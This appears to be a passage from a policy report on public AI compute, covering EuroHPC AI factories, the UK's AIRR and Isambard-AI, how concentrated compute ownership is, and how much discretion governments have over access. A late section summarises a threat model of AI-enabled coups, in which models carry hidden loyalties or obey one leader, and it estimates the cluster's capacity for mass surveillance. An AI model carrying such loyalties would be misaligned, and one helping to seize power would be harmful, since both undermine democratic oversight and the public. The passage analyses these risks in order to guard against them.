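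An AI factory antenna is a national office that links local users to an AI factory abroad. EuroHPC selected 13 antennas in October 2025, with about €55 million from the EU and the same again from participating states, according to AIwire's *EuroHPC JU Selects AI Factory Antennas to Broaden AI Factories Initiative* (2025). That is roughly €8.5 million per antenna, compared with an average purchase price of €64 million for EuroHPC's first eight supercomputers. An antenna gives users advice and remote access, and it may have a few chips of its own for adapting existing models.

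Remote access removes the problem of distance, but host countries keep an advantage. EuroHPC controls at most half of the time on its shared machines, and the rest generally goes to the countries that host or helped pay for them. A researcher in Finland can apply for both the European and the national share of LUMI, while one in a country that paid nothing towards the machine can usually apply only for the European share.

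Skills may be harder to share than computing hardware. The think tank interface found that all but two of the thirteen AI factories it examined had a research or academic partner in their consortium. It warns that limited industrial involvement could make the factories less useful to start-ups. For a start-up that depends on a factory in another country, this may be a bigger problem than the network connection.

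The gigafactories will serve users resident in participating states, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). EuroHPC's existing calls reach a little further, for example to Tunisia. But a researcher in Kenya or Peru cannot lead a project on AIRR, ACCESS or EuroHPC. Such researchers usually get access by joining a team led by someone in a richer country.

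Joining a project is worth much less than leading one, because the leader chooses the research question. Allen and Taufer describe a milder version of this problem inside the United States. In states that NSF's EPSCoR programme supports because they have received less research money, the median R1 university spent $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. Researchers in EPSCoR states may find it easier to join a large project than to run one. If that is true of well-established American universities, it is probably much more true of universities in countries with no supercomputer.

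### Merit, demand and institutional advantage

Concentrated use does not prove that the division is unfair, because some research needs far more computing than other research. A few heavy users appear even within a single institution. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) covers machines that universities run mainly for their own staff and students. At the University of Sydney, six of 657 users each used more than a million processor-hours. At the University of New South Wales, one person ran 19 per cent of all jobs.

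This pattern appears within each university, so differences between universities cannot explain it. The 90 per cent share held by ACCESS's heaviest users is therefore poor evidence of bias. The Australian figures show only that individuals differ, so they do not explain the gap between R1 and master's universities.

R1 universities may well submit better proposals on average, which might explain that gap. If the allocator's only aim is to fund the best proposals, it should accept the result. But proposals are good partly because of earlier advantages, such as pilot experiments on the university's own chips and a colleague who has won before. Each award then makes the next one easier to win, so the gap can widen even when reviewers judge every proposal honestly.

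The move from XSEDE to ACCESS offers some evidence that paperwork kept people away. Under XSEDE, most computing time went through long proposals to a board that met every three months. Since September 2022, applicants for smaller awards have filled in much shorter forms. By June 2026, ACCESS had twice as many projects and project leaders as XSEDE, and it had served 2,082 institutions. But AI-related activity grew tenfold over the same period, so many of the newcomers might have come anyway. The largest awards still require a full review, and they accounted for most of the computing time in White and colleagues' data, so easier entry can bring in many more people without much changing how the time is divided.

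#### Data that could settle it

Separating merit from advantage would require an allocator to release records of refused applications as well as successful ones. The records should include reviewers' scores, the hours each team requested, received and used, its earlier awards, and the other chips and support staff it had. *XSEDE* (Towns, 2023) provides open data on American awards and usage from 2004 to 2022. Researchers could use these data to see who wins repeatedly, but not whose applications were refused.

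With fuller records, researchers could look for unfairness at each stage. If small colleges won computing time less often than R1 universities with the same review scores, the unfairness would lie in the final decision. If they scored lower but produced equally good work per GPU-hour, reviewers would probably be underrating them. If they rarely applied, the problem would arise before review, and only a survey of people who had never applied could explain it.

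UKRI's partial lotteries could provide even better evidence. When a draw decides between proposals in the same tier, the winners and losers should be alike on average, so a later difference in their results would mostly be due to the computing time. UKRI could compare the two groups after two years and check whether time made more difference at small universities than at large ones. If it did, giving priority to need would also produce more research. If it made less difference, the government would have to decide how much research to give up to spread the time more widely.

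Gateway holds a draw every fortnight, so a comparison of winning and losing teams could soon include many of them. Losing teams can apply again, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, and UKRI would have to keep in touch with teams that never received any time. Sending both groups a short questionnaire would cost very little compared with the chips.

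## Whether state clusters reduce the concentration of computing power

Even if a state cluster allocates its computing time fairly, a few companies could still control nearly all of the world's AI computing. Chip suppliers, cloud owners, model developers and countries can each have too much control over it, and a cluster that reduces one group's control can easily increase another's.

### Chips, clouds, developers and countries

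Chip design is probably the most concentrated layer. Nvidia dominates it, and much of the competition comes from its own customers, including Google, which designs chips called TPUs. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the combined computing power of TPUs at the end of 2025 at almost 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, measured by peak speed, or about a fifth of the world total. TPUs weaken Nvidia's position, but they also make Google the largest owner of AI computing, with about 25 per cent.

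Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The best-known model developers mostly rent from these companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI thinks they may use a much larger share within a few years.

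The United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in Epoch's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, according to figures quoted by Human Progress. Epoch later estimated Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent. The earlier figures counted known clusters and the later estimate counts chips sold to companies, so the difference does not show that China's share fell.

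A new site can spread computing power to another country without adding a new AI developer. Epoch AI lists G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as the owner of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI as its user. At Sines, where Portugal wants its gigafactory, the cloud company Nscale owns chips that Microsoft uses. Epoch expects the private Sines campus to reach 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of September 2027, nearly twelve times the minimum for a large gigafactory's first phase.

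| Who holds the power | How concentrated it is | What a state cluster usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | Nvidia dominates, with Google's TPUs a major alternative | Adds to the leader's sales, unless the state buys from someone else |
| Cloud owners | Five US companies own 71% | Adds one small owner, or more business for the five if the state rents from them |
| Model developers | A few companies are expanding faster than the world total | Helps universities and small firms build models below the frontier |
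| Countries | The United States has most of the capacity | Adds machines at home, usually with American chips |

### Public and private shares

Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of AI supercomputing rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Over that period, public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by a factor of 2.7.

The 20 per cent public share is a baseline rather than a current figure, and comes from an incomplete list. Epoch AI searched news articles, used a language model to find the supercomputers they mentioned, added existing lists such as the Top500 ranking, and looked up each machine's chips and owner by hand. Companies have more reason than universities to avoid publicising a cluster, so the list probably understates the private share. If the public and private growth rates continued, the public share would fall to about 14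 per cent after one year and 10 per cent after two.

Epoch's newer ownership data, which run to the end of 2025, do not give the share owned by public bodies. They start from estimated chip sales and assign the chips to owners using company accounts and analysts' research. National laboratories are grouped under "Other", with smaller cloud companies and firms that buy their own chips. Excluding the five hyperscalers and the Chinese companies leaves about 24 per cent, so public bodies outside China can own no more than that. Their share is almost certainly far lower, because the 24 per cent also includes businesses such as CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company.

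Government support is much more common than government ownership. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support or arrange. These projects accounted for around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch notes that companies appear to own most of the resulting capacity.

Each public cluster has a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the total, so the world had roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips are about 0.03 per cent of that. *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025) reports that JUPITER in Germany has 24,000 Nvidia chips, or 0.12 per cent. The seven planned gigafactories would start with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents between them, which is 1.1 per cent of the 2025 total, but the total will be much larger by the time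 they open. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

### A year's award in a few hours

The largest award IT4Innovations lists on EuroHPC's industrial route is 2.4 million GPU-hours, to be used within a period of up to a year. Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips in 2025 and could provide that many GPU-hours in 12 hours.

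That comparison is out of date. Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2, a newer site in the same city, as the largest by compute, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 could supply the whole award in just over an hour and a half.

Some public projects receive more computing time than the ordinary access routes allow. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium building open language models, received over 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines in December 2025 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a small French model used far less, 574,564 GPU-hours on the public Jean Zay machine.

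| Amount of computing | GPU-hours | Time on 200,000 chips | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie, a small open model | 574,564 | 2.9 hours | 23 minutes |
| Largest listed EuroHPC industrial award | 2.4 million | 12 hours | 1.6 hours |
| OpenEuroLLM's award | 10 million | 50 hours | 6.8 hours |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 10 days | 32 hours |

The table treats every GPU-hour as an hour on an H100. Some EuroHPC machines have older or different chips, so a European award may provide less computing power than the table shows.

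Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 is an estimate. It uses satellite images, counts of the cooling fans outside each building, permits and company statements to work out how much power the computers can draw, then infers the number and type of chips from the power. The 99 sites in its data cover about 46 per cent of global AI compute, but the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026), dated 6 November, lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, against 1,246 in the latest figures. If its compute was proportionally lower, Colossus 2 would have taken about two hours to supply the largest award.

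A private site may also be used for more than one model at a time. Epoch lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside its owner. It would be fairer to compare a EuroHPC award with the computing power one customer gets at such a site, but those contracts are usually secret.

### What public capacity can do at this size

#### Checking other people's models

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues for public research capacity on grounds of scientific freedom, because academics without large amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their models. On this view, universities need only enough compute to test those claims without depending on the companies that make them.

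The best argument for a state cluster of modest size is that it lets researchers study existing models, since running a model takes much less computing than training one. A single large AIRR award could provide enough computing to run trillions of words through an open model with 70 billion parameters. But more GPUs do not help researchers study the internal workings of a closed model if the company won't give them access.

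#### Open models and the Swiss example

Developers have also used public machines to train models that anyone can download. LUMI in Finland and JUPITER supported TildeOpen, a model with more than 30 billion parameters. Training Lucie, another such model, took about three months and used roughly 5 per cent of the annual capacity of one part of Jean Zay, so a national machine could support quite a few projects of this kind.

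The computing time used to train Lucie also shows how much depends on engineering skill. At six operations per parameter per token, training 7 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly 70,000 GPU-hours at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, but the project used eight times as many. Failed runs and restarts may account for some of the difference, and code that kept the chips well below their top speed probably accounts for some too. Good engineers could have helped the project more than extra hardware.

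Switzerland's Apertus is the strongest example. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technical university in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public machine with 10,752 Nvidia chips. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would take 4.4 million GPU-hours, or 17 days on all of Alps and three hours on Colossus 2. The actual run took longer because the team used only part of Alps.

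In its developers' tests, Apertus came close to the best fully open models on tasks in many languages. It was weaker than leading company models at mathematics and programming. The team released the model, its training code and the methods for rebuilding the dataset, so outsiders can study how it learned, which they can rarely do with a company's model. Swisscom, the national telecoms company, offered Apertus to business customers from the start.

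Apertus shows that a public institution can build a serious model from scratch. It is weaker evidence that doing so changes the market, because companies also release strong models for free. In October 2026, the leading open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index came from the Chinese company Z.ai and was six to seven months behind the closed models. A start-up that only wants a capable free model will probably choose one from a company. Apertus is more useful to people who care where the training data came from, or who need a language that companies neglect.

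#### Bargaining power

A team awarded time on a state cluster can turn down a bad deal from a cloud company, which may help that team a lot. The award does little for anyone else unless the state has a great many chips.

Suppose customers rent a million chips from private clouds at £2.50 an hour, and the state opens a cloud with 20,000 more at £1.70. The state's chips fill up straight away, and everybody else goes on paying the private price. If a 1 per cent price cut raises demand by 1 per cent, and private supply stays the same, the extra 2 per cent of supply lowers the private price by about 2 per cent, or 5p. To lower it by 50p, the state would need about 250,000 chips.

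### Too small, and soon out of date

The gap in spending is even wider than the gap in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. The €2 billion that the EU and its member states have so far lined up for gigafactories would cover about three weeks of that. Under Epoch's cost model of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost around $47 billion, more than the €30 billion of public and private money that the EU expects for all seven gigafactories.

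Slow construction widens the gap between gigafactories and the largest private sites. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A medium-scale gigafactory initially needs only as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory has now, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, when the first gigafactories could still be under construction. A large gigafactory that opened with the minimum 40,000 would be about 1 per cent of Hyperion's size.

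This matters a great deal for the claim that gigafactories will let Europe train models that compete with those of the leading American developers, but little for research that doesn't need a frontier-sized machine.

#### Interface's study of thirteen AI factories

Lemke and Schneider, who work for interface, a think tank, examined the EU's first thirteen AI factories by size, partners and location. They concluded that the factories suit research and medium-sized models but can't support commercial AI across the EU at scale.

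Only slightly more than half of the thirteen factories have a partner that is a private firm or whose job is to support private firms, and only three connect users with funders. Nine target at least five industries, which suggests that most do little to build on local strengths. Only two are in or near the major AI talent hubs of Paris and Barcelona. A firm that uses up its award of computing time may have to apply again and wait, while a private cloud provider will sell it more immediately.

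EuroHPC's defenders can point to the gigafactories, which EuroHPC JU describes as industry-led and built around services, including large training runs, fine-tuning and inference. This is a better response to the complaint about commercial services than to the one about scale. The study's list of partners is a poor guide to who uses the machines, since a university can run a cluster that start-ups like. Two of the most powerful machines had no room for new large industrial awards because of high demand. The study was also early, and Lemke and Schneider acknowledge that the factories had yet to show their value.

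They suggest giving growing firms "off-ramps to hyperscalers for successful models", meaning an easy way to move to a big commercial cloud. This is sensible for the firms, which need somewhere to serve their customers, but it could hinder efforts to reduce concentration. If every successful start-up leaves for Amazon or Microsoft, public money will have helped to develop future clients for those companies.

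### Public money and the dominant suppliers

Most of the machines in this comparison run on Nvidia chips, including Isambard-AI, JUPITER, Alps and the part of Jean Zay used to train Lucie. When a government buys one to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies, it pays the leading American chip company, and its researchers spend years writing software for Nvidia's hardware. The purchase therefore shifts a little market power from the cloud companies to Nvidia.

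Renting from a large cloud company, or accepting its credits, strengthens that company's position. Before NAIRR existed, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two New York research organisations, argued in *Democratize AI?* (2021) that licensing its infrastructure from big technology companies would entrench those companies in the name of democratising AI. Marciniak raises the same worry about universities in general, where cloud credits give researchers tools they could not otherwise afford but may also steer them towards topics that suit the provider's platform.

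Supporters of NAIRR reasonably replied that researchers needed computing sooner than the government could build it, and that the programme did not have to depend on companies alone. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had campaigned for a national resource, proposed combining commercial cloud credits with publicly owned machines, as NAIRR now does.

Settling AI Now's objection requires knowing how much computing would remain if the companies withdrew. If public machines supplied 80 per cent of the computing hours, losing the donors would be an inconvenience, but if they supplied only 20 per cent, it would end most of the research. NSF's counts of projects and contributors don't show the public share of hours, so the objection remains open. The same test would apply to the credits that companies have promised to the Genesis Mission.

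### Other remedies

#### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts and stop a company from forcing customers to buy two products together, none of which requires the state to buy chips. But they generally need to show that a company dominates a market or that a deal would harm competition, and by the usual measure, ownership of AI compute is less concentrated than it appears.

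The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Google has about 25 per cent of AI compute, and the other four hyperscalers together have 46 per cent. The five contribute about 1,150 to the index if those four have equal shares, and at most about 1,700 if their shares are unequal but none exceeds Google's. In the GPU design market, Nvidia's 90 per cent share in 2024 alone puts the index at 8,100 or more.

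Chips in a data centre are not a market in the legal sense, because a company may keep most of them for itself. A competition authority would have to look at the capacity offered for rent. On this calculation, chip design still seems a more obvious target for competition law than cloud ownership. The concern with clouds is more about vertical integration, where one company owns the chips, rents them out, develops models and controls the software through which people use those models. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, partly because apparently rival models can depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

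#### Rules for equal service

A government could instead require large clouds to serve all customers on equal terms, as it often requires of railways and telephone networks. This would address a conflict of interest. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers, including Anthropic, which competes with that laboratory. Under the rule, Google could not charge Anthropic more or make it wait longer because it is a rival.

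A rule requiring cloud companies to serve customers on equal terms would be hard to define when there are not enough chips. A regulator might have to decide whether Google's own training runs must queue with everyone else's. The rule would not cover Meta, which does not rent out its chips, unless the government forced it to open a cloud business. It would also need an exception for customers who fail a safety or identity check, and a cloud company could misuse that exception to turn away competitors. The rule would not help a university with no money, because a cloud company could still refuse any customer who cannot pay.

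#### A public cloud for paying customers

A state could also sell computing time to anyone who pays, as Japan does with ABCI. LUMI offers free access to AI start-ups and small firms, and paid access to other companies. Unlike a research award, a state-run cloud could host a company's finished product and keep hosting it as the company grew. Customers would not need to convince a panel that their ideas were innovative, and their fees could help pay for the next machine.

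A public cloud's finances would be precarious. On the earlier figures for owning chips, one that stayed 80 per cent busy for five years could undercut a £2 private price by about 15 per cent. If the machine were worth running for only three years, the cloud would lose money on every hour it sold at that price. Taxpayers would then subsidise commercial customers, including some that could easily pay the full price. Public ownership would also concentrate power in the state, which would make the decisions about those customers.

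A public cloud and an equal-service rule would work better together. The rule would protect customers who need more chips than the state has, and the public cloud would give regulators their own figures on what an hour of computing costs.

### When public compute would change the market

The first obstacle is the growth of global AI computing capacity, which increased by a factor of about 2.6 in the latest year that Epoch measured. Britain's plan to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 implies growth by a factor of about 1.8 a year over five years. If both rates continued, AIRR's share of the world total would fall by almost a third every year, even if Britain met its target. A programme intended to affect prices has to grow as fast as the market, and few governments could achieve that alone. Joint purchasing through EuroHPC is more realistic.

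The capacity also has to be available for ordinary business. A three-month award helps a firm test an idea, but a firm that can't serve customers from the same machine must move to a private cloud as soon as the idea works. To compete for these firms, a public cluster would have to offer renewable contracts, reliable service and software that also runs elsewhere. Large buyers also must not take most of the capacity. A gigafactory that rents most of its chips to a hyperscaler may help local construction and tax revenue, but the hyperscaler would still control the computing.

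Governments probably have their best chance of reducing concentration among chip suppliers. An order for 25,000 chips is small for Nvidia, but it could pay for a smaller company's next design. AIRR and LUMI already use chips from Nvidia's rivals. Users have to adapt their programs to these chips, so a government that buys them also needs to pay for engineers to help.

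## When the government decides who may compute

When a government builds a cluster to reduce a few companies' control over computing power, it gains some of that control itself. A minister who wanted to use it politically could usually do so without rejecting anyone by name. The government can leave a subject off the priority list, reserve chips for firms it favours, turn applicants down without giving a reason, or pause a project already under way. It can also learn what people are working on from their application forms and the operator's records.

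Whoever runs a shared computer needs most of these powers. Somebody has to set priorities when chips are scarce, and a national computer should be able to help in an epidemic. The harder issue is how much discretion officials have and who can check how they use it.

### How Isambard-AI's purposes widened

Isambard-AI's 2023 grant put AI safety research first and named the future AI Security Institute (AISI) as a user. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Under the grant terms published by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, its work on the machine should not lead to commercial outcomes.

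Williams and Alam, in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, slides from early in the project, listed separate shares of the machine for the safety institute, the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, which hosts it. UKRI would manage access and have "discretion as to use and prioritisation". The slides marked start-ups "TBD".

In June 2025, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and public-sector researchers a week to propose short projects in four areas, including AI for defence and national security. An independent panel of AI researchers would judge the proposals. UKRI also lists defence among the eight priority industrial sectors for Gateway, its entry-level route.

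DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) made these choices general policy the following month. One of its principles is "Inclusivity, but not equality", which means AIRR is open to all but officials will not spread its capacity thinly. Another commits the government to using AIRR in crises, including public health threats and "security scenarios". The policy divides capacity into general use, scientific missions chosen by the government, and dedicated tracks for AISI and Sovereign AI, each of which allocates its own time.

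Within about three years, the government opened a machine bought for safety research, universities and public bodies to defence projects and commercial start-ups. It did this through policy papers and calls for proposals. Elected ministers are entitled to care about defence and economic growth, but a later government could change the machine's permitted uses just as easily, for example by dropping AI safety or adding software for monitoring protests.

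### Sovereign AI as investor, supplier and customer

Sovereign AI has the most openly selective route into AIRR. In April 2026 it announced its first investment, in the infrastructure company Callosum, and gave computing time to six other start-ups. Each of the six could receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. If all six received the maximum, they would use about an eighth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

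Sovereign AI chose them through an open competition with four criteria: strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for compute. Officials can test technical quality and need against evidence. Strategic relevance leaves more room for political judgement, because a government can call almost anything strategic. The six include Cosine, which builds coding models for defence and national security, and Odyssey, whose simulated worlds have military as well as civilian uses. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* now lists such "dual-use systems" among its focus areas.

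The fund also negotiated a right of first refusal with some of the six. Such a right normally lets its holder invest before the company can offer the investment to others. The government reasons that the public should share in the value its computers help create. That is fair, but the right can deter private investors, who may spend weeks on a deal only for the state to take it. A start-up that accepts free chips may therefore become more dependent on the government for money.

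Some companies receive both forms of support at once. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) reports that Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design chemicals, received an investment and AIRR time in November. Sovereign AI also has up to £180 million to buy new AI systems for the public sector. Its first challenges include AI for soldiers in close combat and ways to make AIRR more efficient. The government could therefore be one company's shareholder, computer supplier and main customer.

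A founder in that position would have good reason to keep quiet about a policy she thought was wrong, even if no official threatened her, because the government would decide whether she got her next million GPU-hours.

#### How large the reserved share is

The government has not given a clear figure for Sovereign AI's share. In March 2026, Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* put start-up access at around £20 million a year. At an illustrative £2 per GPU-hour, that is 10 million GPU-hours, or 21 per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity.

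In June the fund doubled the compute available to its start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) doesn't give the old or new total. If the £20 million was the starting point, the new total would be about 42 per cent of Isambard-AI. The true share could be much lower, because some of the time may be on the Cambridge machines and the government may value a GPU-hour at more than £2.

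In three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Many applicants were turned away or given fewer hours than they requested, so the reasons for choosing the winners matter a good deal. The effect on everyone else matters too, because UKRI cannot award universities the hours reserved for Sovereign AI's companies.

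#### Conflicts of interest

In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament, junior minister Narayan (2026) says that ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk but do not normally pick companies. An investment committee makes individual "investment and funding decisions" up to a set limit. It reports monthly to the board of a government-owned company and to a second board that oversees strategy. Narayan doesn't specify whether the same committee awards computing time.

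Suzanne Ashman, the fund's managing partner, chairs the committee and previously worked in venture capital. Officials ran the recruitment without ministers. She must step aside from decisions that involve her personal or financial interests, under arrangements agreed with the department's most senior civil servant. James Wise, who chairs Sovereign AI, is also a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital, according to TechRound. People who know how to pick start-ups usually have ties to some of them, so hiring different experts would be unlikely to avoid such conflicts.

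Stepping aside from decisions that pose a conflict of interest works only if somebody can tell when it should happen. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) names no companies or holdings, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether she stepped aside from the right decisions. The UK government disclosed more about the chair of the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, listing his outside jobs and company directorships and describing the measures agreed to manage conflicts. Sovereign AI could publish the same details for everyone who decides on investments or compute.

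Members of Parliament have begun to ask whether stepping aside from decisions is always enough. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) concerns another public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose chair had taken a senior role at Anthropic. The committee asked the government whether any conflict of interest would be serious enough to require a change of job. This is a good question to ask about Sovereign AI too, because a person who has to miss half the decisions cannot really run a fund.

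### AISI moves closer to the prime minister

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for AI strategy and for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A new AI Taskforce directs the strategy, and its chair reports directly to the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026).

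AISI may gain influence from the move, because a warning about a dangerous model will reach the prime minister faster from the next office than from a junior department. But AISI now sits beside a taskforce whose job is to promote growth through AI, and a year earlier DSIT had said that the institute needed to operate independently. AISI also has guaranteed computing time and decides how to use it, so its independence affects who controls public chips as well as who writes safety reports.

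The changes show how quickly responsibility can move. The House of Lords put an urgent question to the government about the end of DSIT, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026). In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). An applicant with a complaint during those months might have struggled to find out which minister was responsible.

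### Refusal and withdrawal

The UK government told applicants to AIRR's cloud pilot that it could not give them individual feedback. Officials have an ordinary reason for this, since they must choose about 20 projects quickly and writing to every rejected applicant takes time. But without an explanation, neither the firm nor anyone else can tell whether a proposal was rejected because it was weak or because it was unwelcome, so an official's bias could go undetected.

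A rejected applicant in England can ask a court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, rationally and fairly but does not decide who should have won. The applicant must usually start within three months, and English law does not require public bodies to give reasons for every decision. A case can easily cost more than the £20,000 or so that a Gateway award is worth. Freedom of information requests are cheaper and cover UKRI, but exemptions can protect commercial details.

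Withdrawing access can do more damage than refusing it, because a team may already have hired people. In April 2025, for example, the US government froze more than $2 billion of research funding for Harvard University after the university rejected demands about its governance, hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled in September that the government had acted unlawfully, partly because it had retaliated against protected speech, and the government appealed.

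Harvard waited almost five months for the first ruling in that dispute, which concerned money rather than computing time. A Gateway or Rapid Access award lasts three months, so a project that lost its access for political reasons could win in court long after its hours would have expired. UKRI promises to reschedule projects that it pauses for urgent national needs. That would help in a real emergency, but less if officials used "urgent" loosely.

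#### State coordination in China

In China the government coordinates computing capacity on a much larger scale, including capacity it does not own. In 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs under a plan called East Data, West Computing, which steers work from crowded eastern cities to western regions with more land and power. The government has since been linking public and private data centres into a national network. This makes economic sense because idle chips in one province can serve users in another.

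China also controls what AI services may tell the public. Since August 2023, it has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A developer that relies on official support for its chips can therefore also need official approval for its product.

A network that shares idle capacity is not in itself evidence that officials deny critics compute. But if they did, a developer would have less recourse in China than in Britain, because Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party and no newspaper or opposition party can press the case. The British government's discretion over AIRR looks tolerable partly because independent courts, newspapers and opposition parties can challenge its decisions.

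### Could a state cluster help someone seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most developed version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead. A leader might build systems that obey him personally, somebody might hide a loyalty in a model that others trust, or a small group might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's.

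Isambard-AI is poorly suited to the last of these. It is far too small to train a frontier model, and any model a government could download to run on it is also available to that government's opponents. AISI's work with companies, which sometimes gives it access to models before release, seems a likelier source of exclusive capability than its share of the cluster.

Isambard-AI could, however, run an existing open model of 70 billion parameters at about 3.9 million tokens a second, if inference reaches 10 per cent of the chips' peak speed, as assumed earlier. That is enough to read roughly 3,500 words a day for every person in Britain. A government that already had people's messages could use such a machine to search them for dissent, and a smaller model would let it read several times as much. AIRR's planned twentyfold expansion would increase this capacity further.

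So one national cluster has too few chips for the larger scenarios but plenty for surveillance. But a government wouldn't need Isambard-AI for surveillance. At £2 per chip per hour, it could rent the same number of chips for about £95 million a year, a small sum for a defence ministry. It might even prefer to rent, because Isambard-AI would be poorly suited to secret work. University staff run the machine, users on hundreds of other projects would notice if it became unavailable, and the terms exclude material classified above OFFICIAL.

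A closed cluster that a security agency owned and ran would worry Davidson and colleagues more, and rightly. Who operates a machine and who else uses it can matter as much as how many chips it has. DSIT planned to let private partners build and perhaps operate future AIRR systems. If ministers choose operators who depend on government contracts and have a single official customer, those systems will lack some of the protection that a shared university machine provides almost by accident.

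#### Slower kinds of influence

A government could also entrench itself without anything like a coup. Suppose it left research on police surveillance off the priority list for ten years while funding better surveillance tools. Each award might look reasonable, but the country would end up with many people who could build such tools and few who could criticise them with evidence.

A cluster of Isambard-AI's size is large enough for this because its effect depends on its share of academic computing rather than of the world's. Scholars could buy computing time elsewhere, but most have little money. This seems to me the more realistic danger for AIRR, and it is harder to spot than an open seizure of power.

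### Why an elected government may still be the better owner

Private owners also have wide discretion. A cloud company can refuse most customers without giving a reason, and the public cannot send it freedom of information requests or vote out its board. British ministers, by contrast, had to answer questions in Parliament about copyright on AIRR, the appointment of Sovereign AI's managing partner and the break-up of DSIT. Someone who believes computing power will soon matter as much as money or weapons could reasonably want it to be under that kind of scrutiny.

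A customer whom Amazon rejects can try Microsoft, but a researcher who cannot afford either may have only one national programme to apply to. Voters judge governments on health, taxes and much else, so an unfair award of GPU-hours will hardly ever make a minister lose an election. Most oversight comes from courts and committees, which act after the award has been made.

The argument from accountability is also weakest in the case that most worries Davidson and colleagues, an attempt to seize power. It assumes that elections will continue and that officials will obey judges, but somebody trying to seize power would attack those institutions first. Democratic control is therefore a real advantage over private ownership against everyday favouritism, but to guard against a seizure of power, it is safer if several institutions hold computing power and none can quickly take over the rest.

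### Safeguards in Britain

Britain has parts of most of the obvious safeguards. The last column of this table lists additions that are only proposals.

| Safeguard | What exists | What could be added |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length allocator | UKRI runs the open calls, with BIST involved in final decisions | The same distance from ministers for Sovereign AI's compute |
| Published awards | Press releases name some companies, and UKRI may publish award details | A full list with hours, purpose and route |
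| Reasons and appeals | Reviews on some routes, and judicial review | Short reasons for every refusal and a fast appeal |
| Outside audit | Funders can inspect grant records and require independently examined accounts | An audit of who received time and why |
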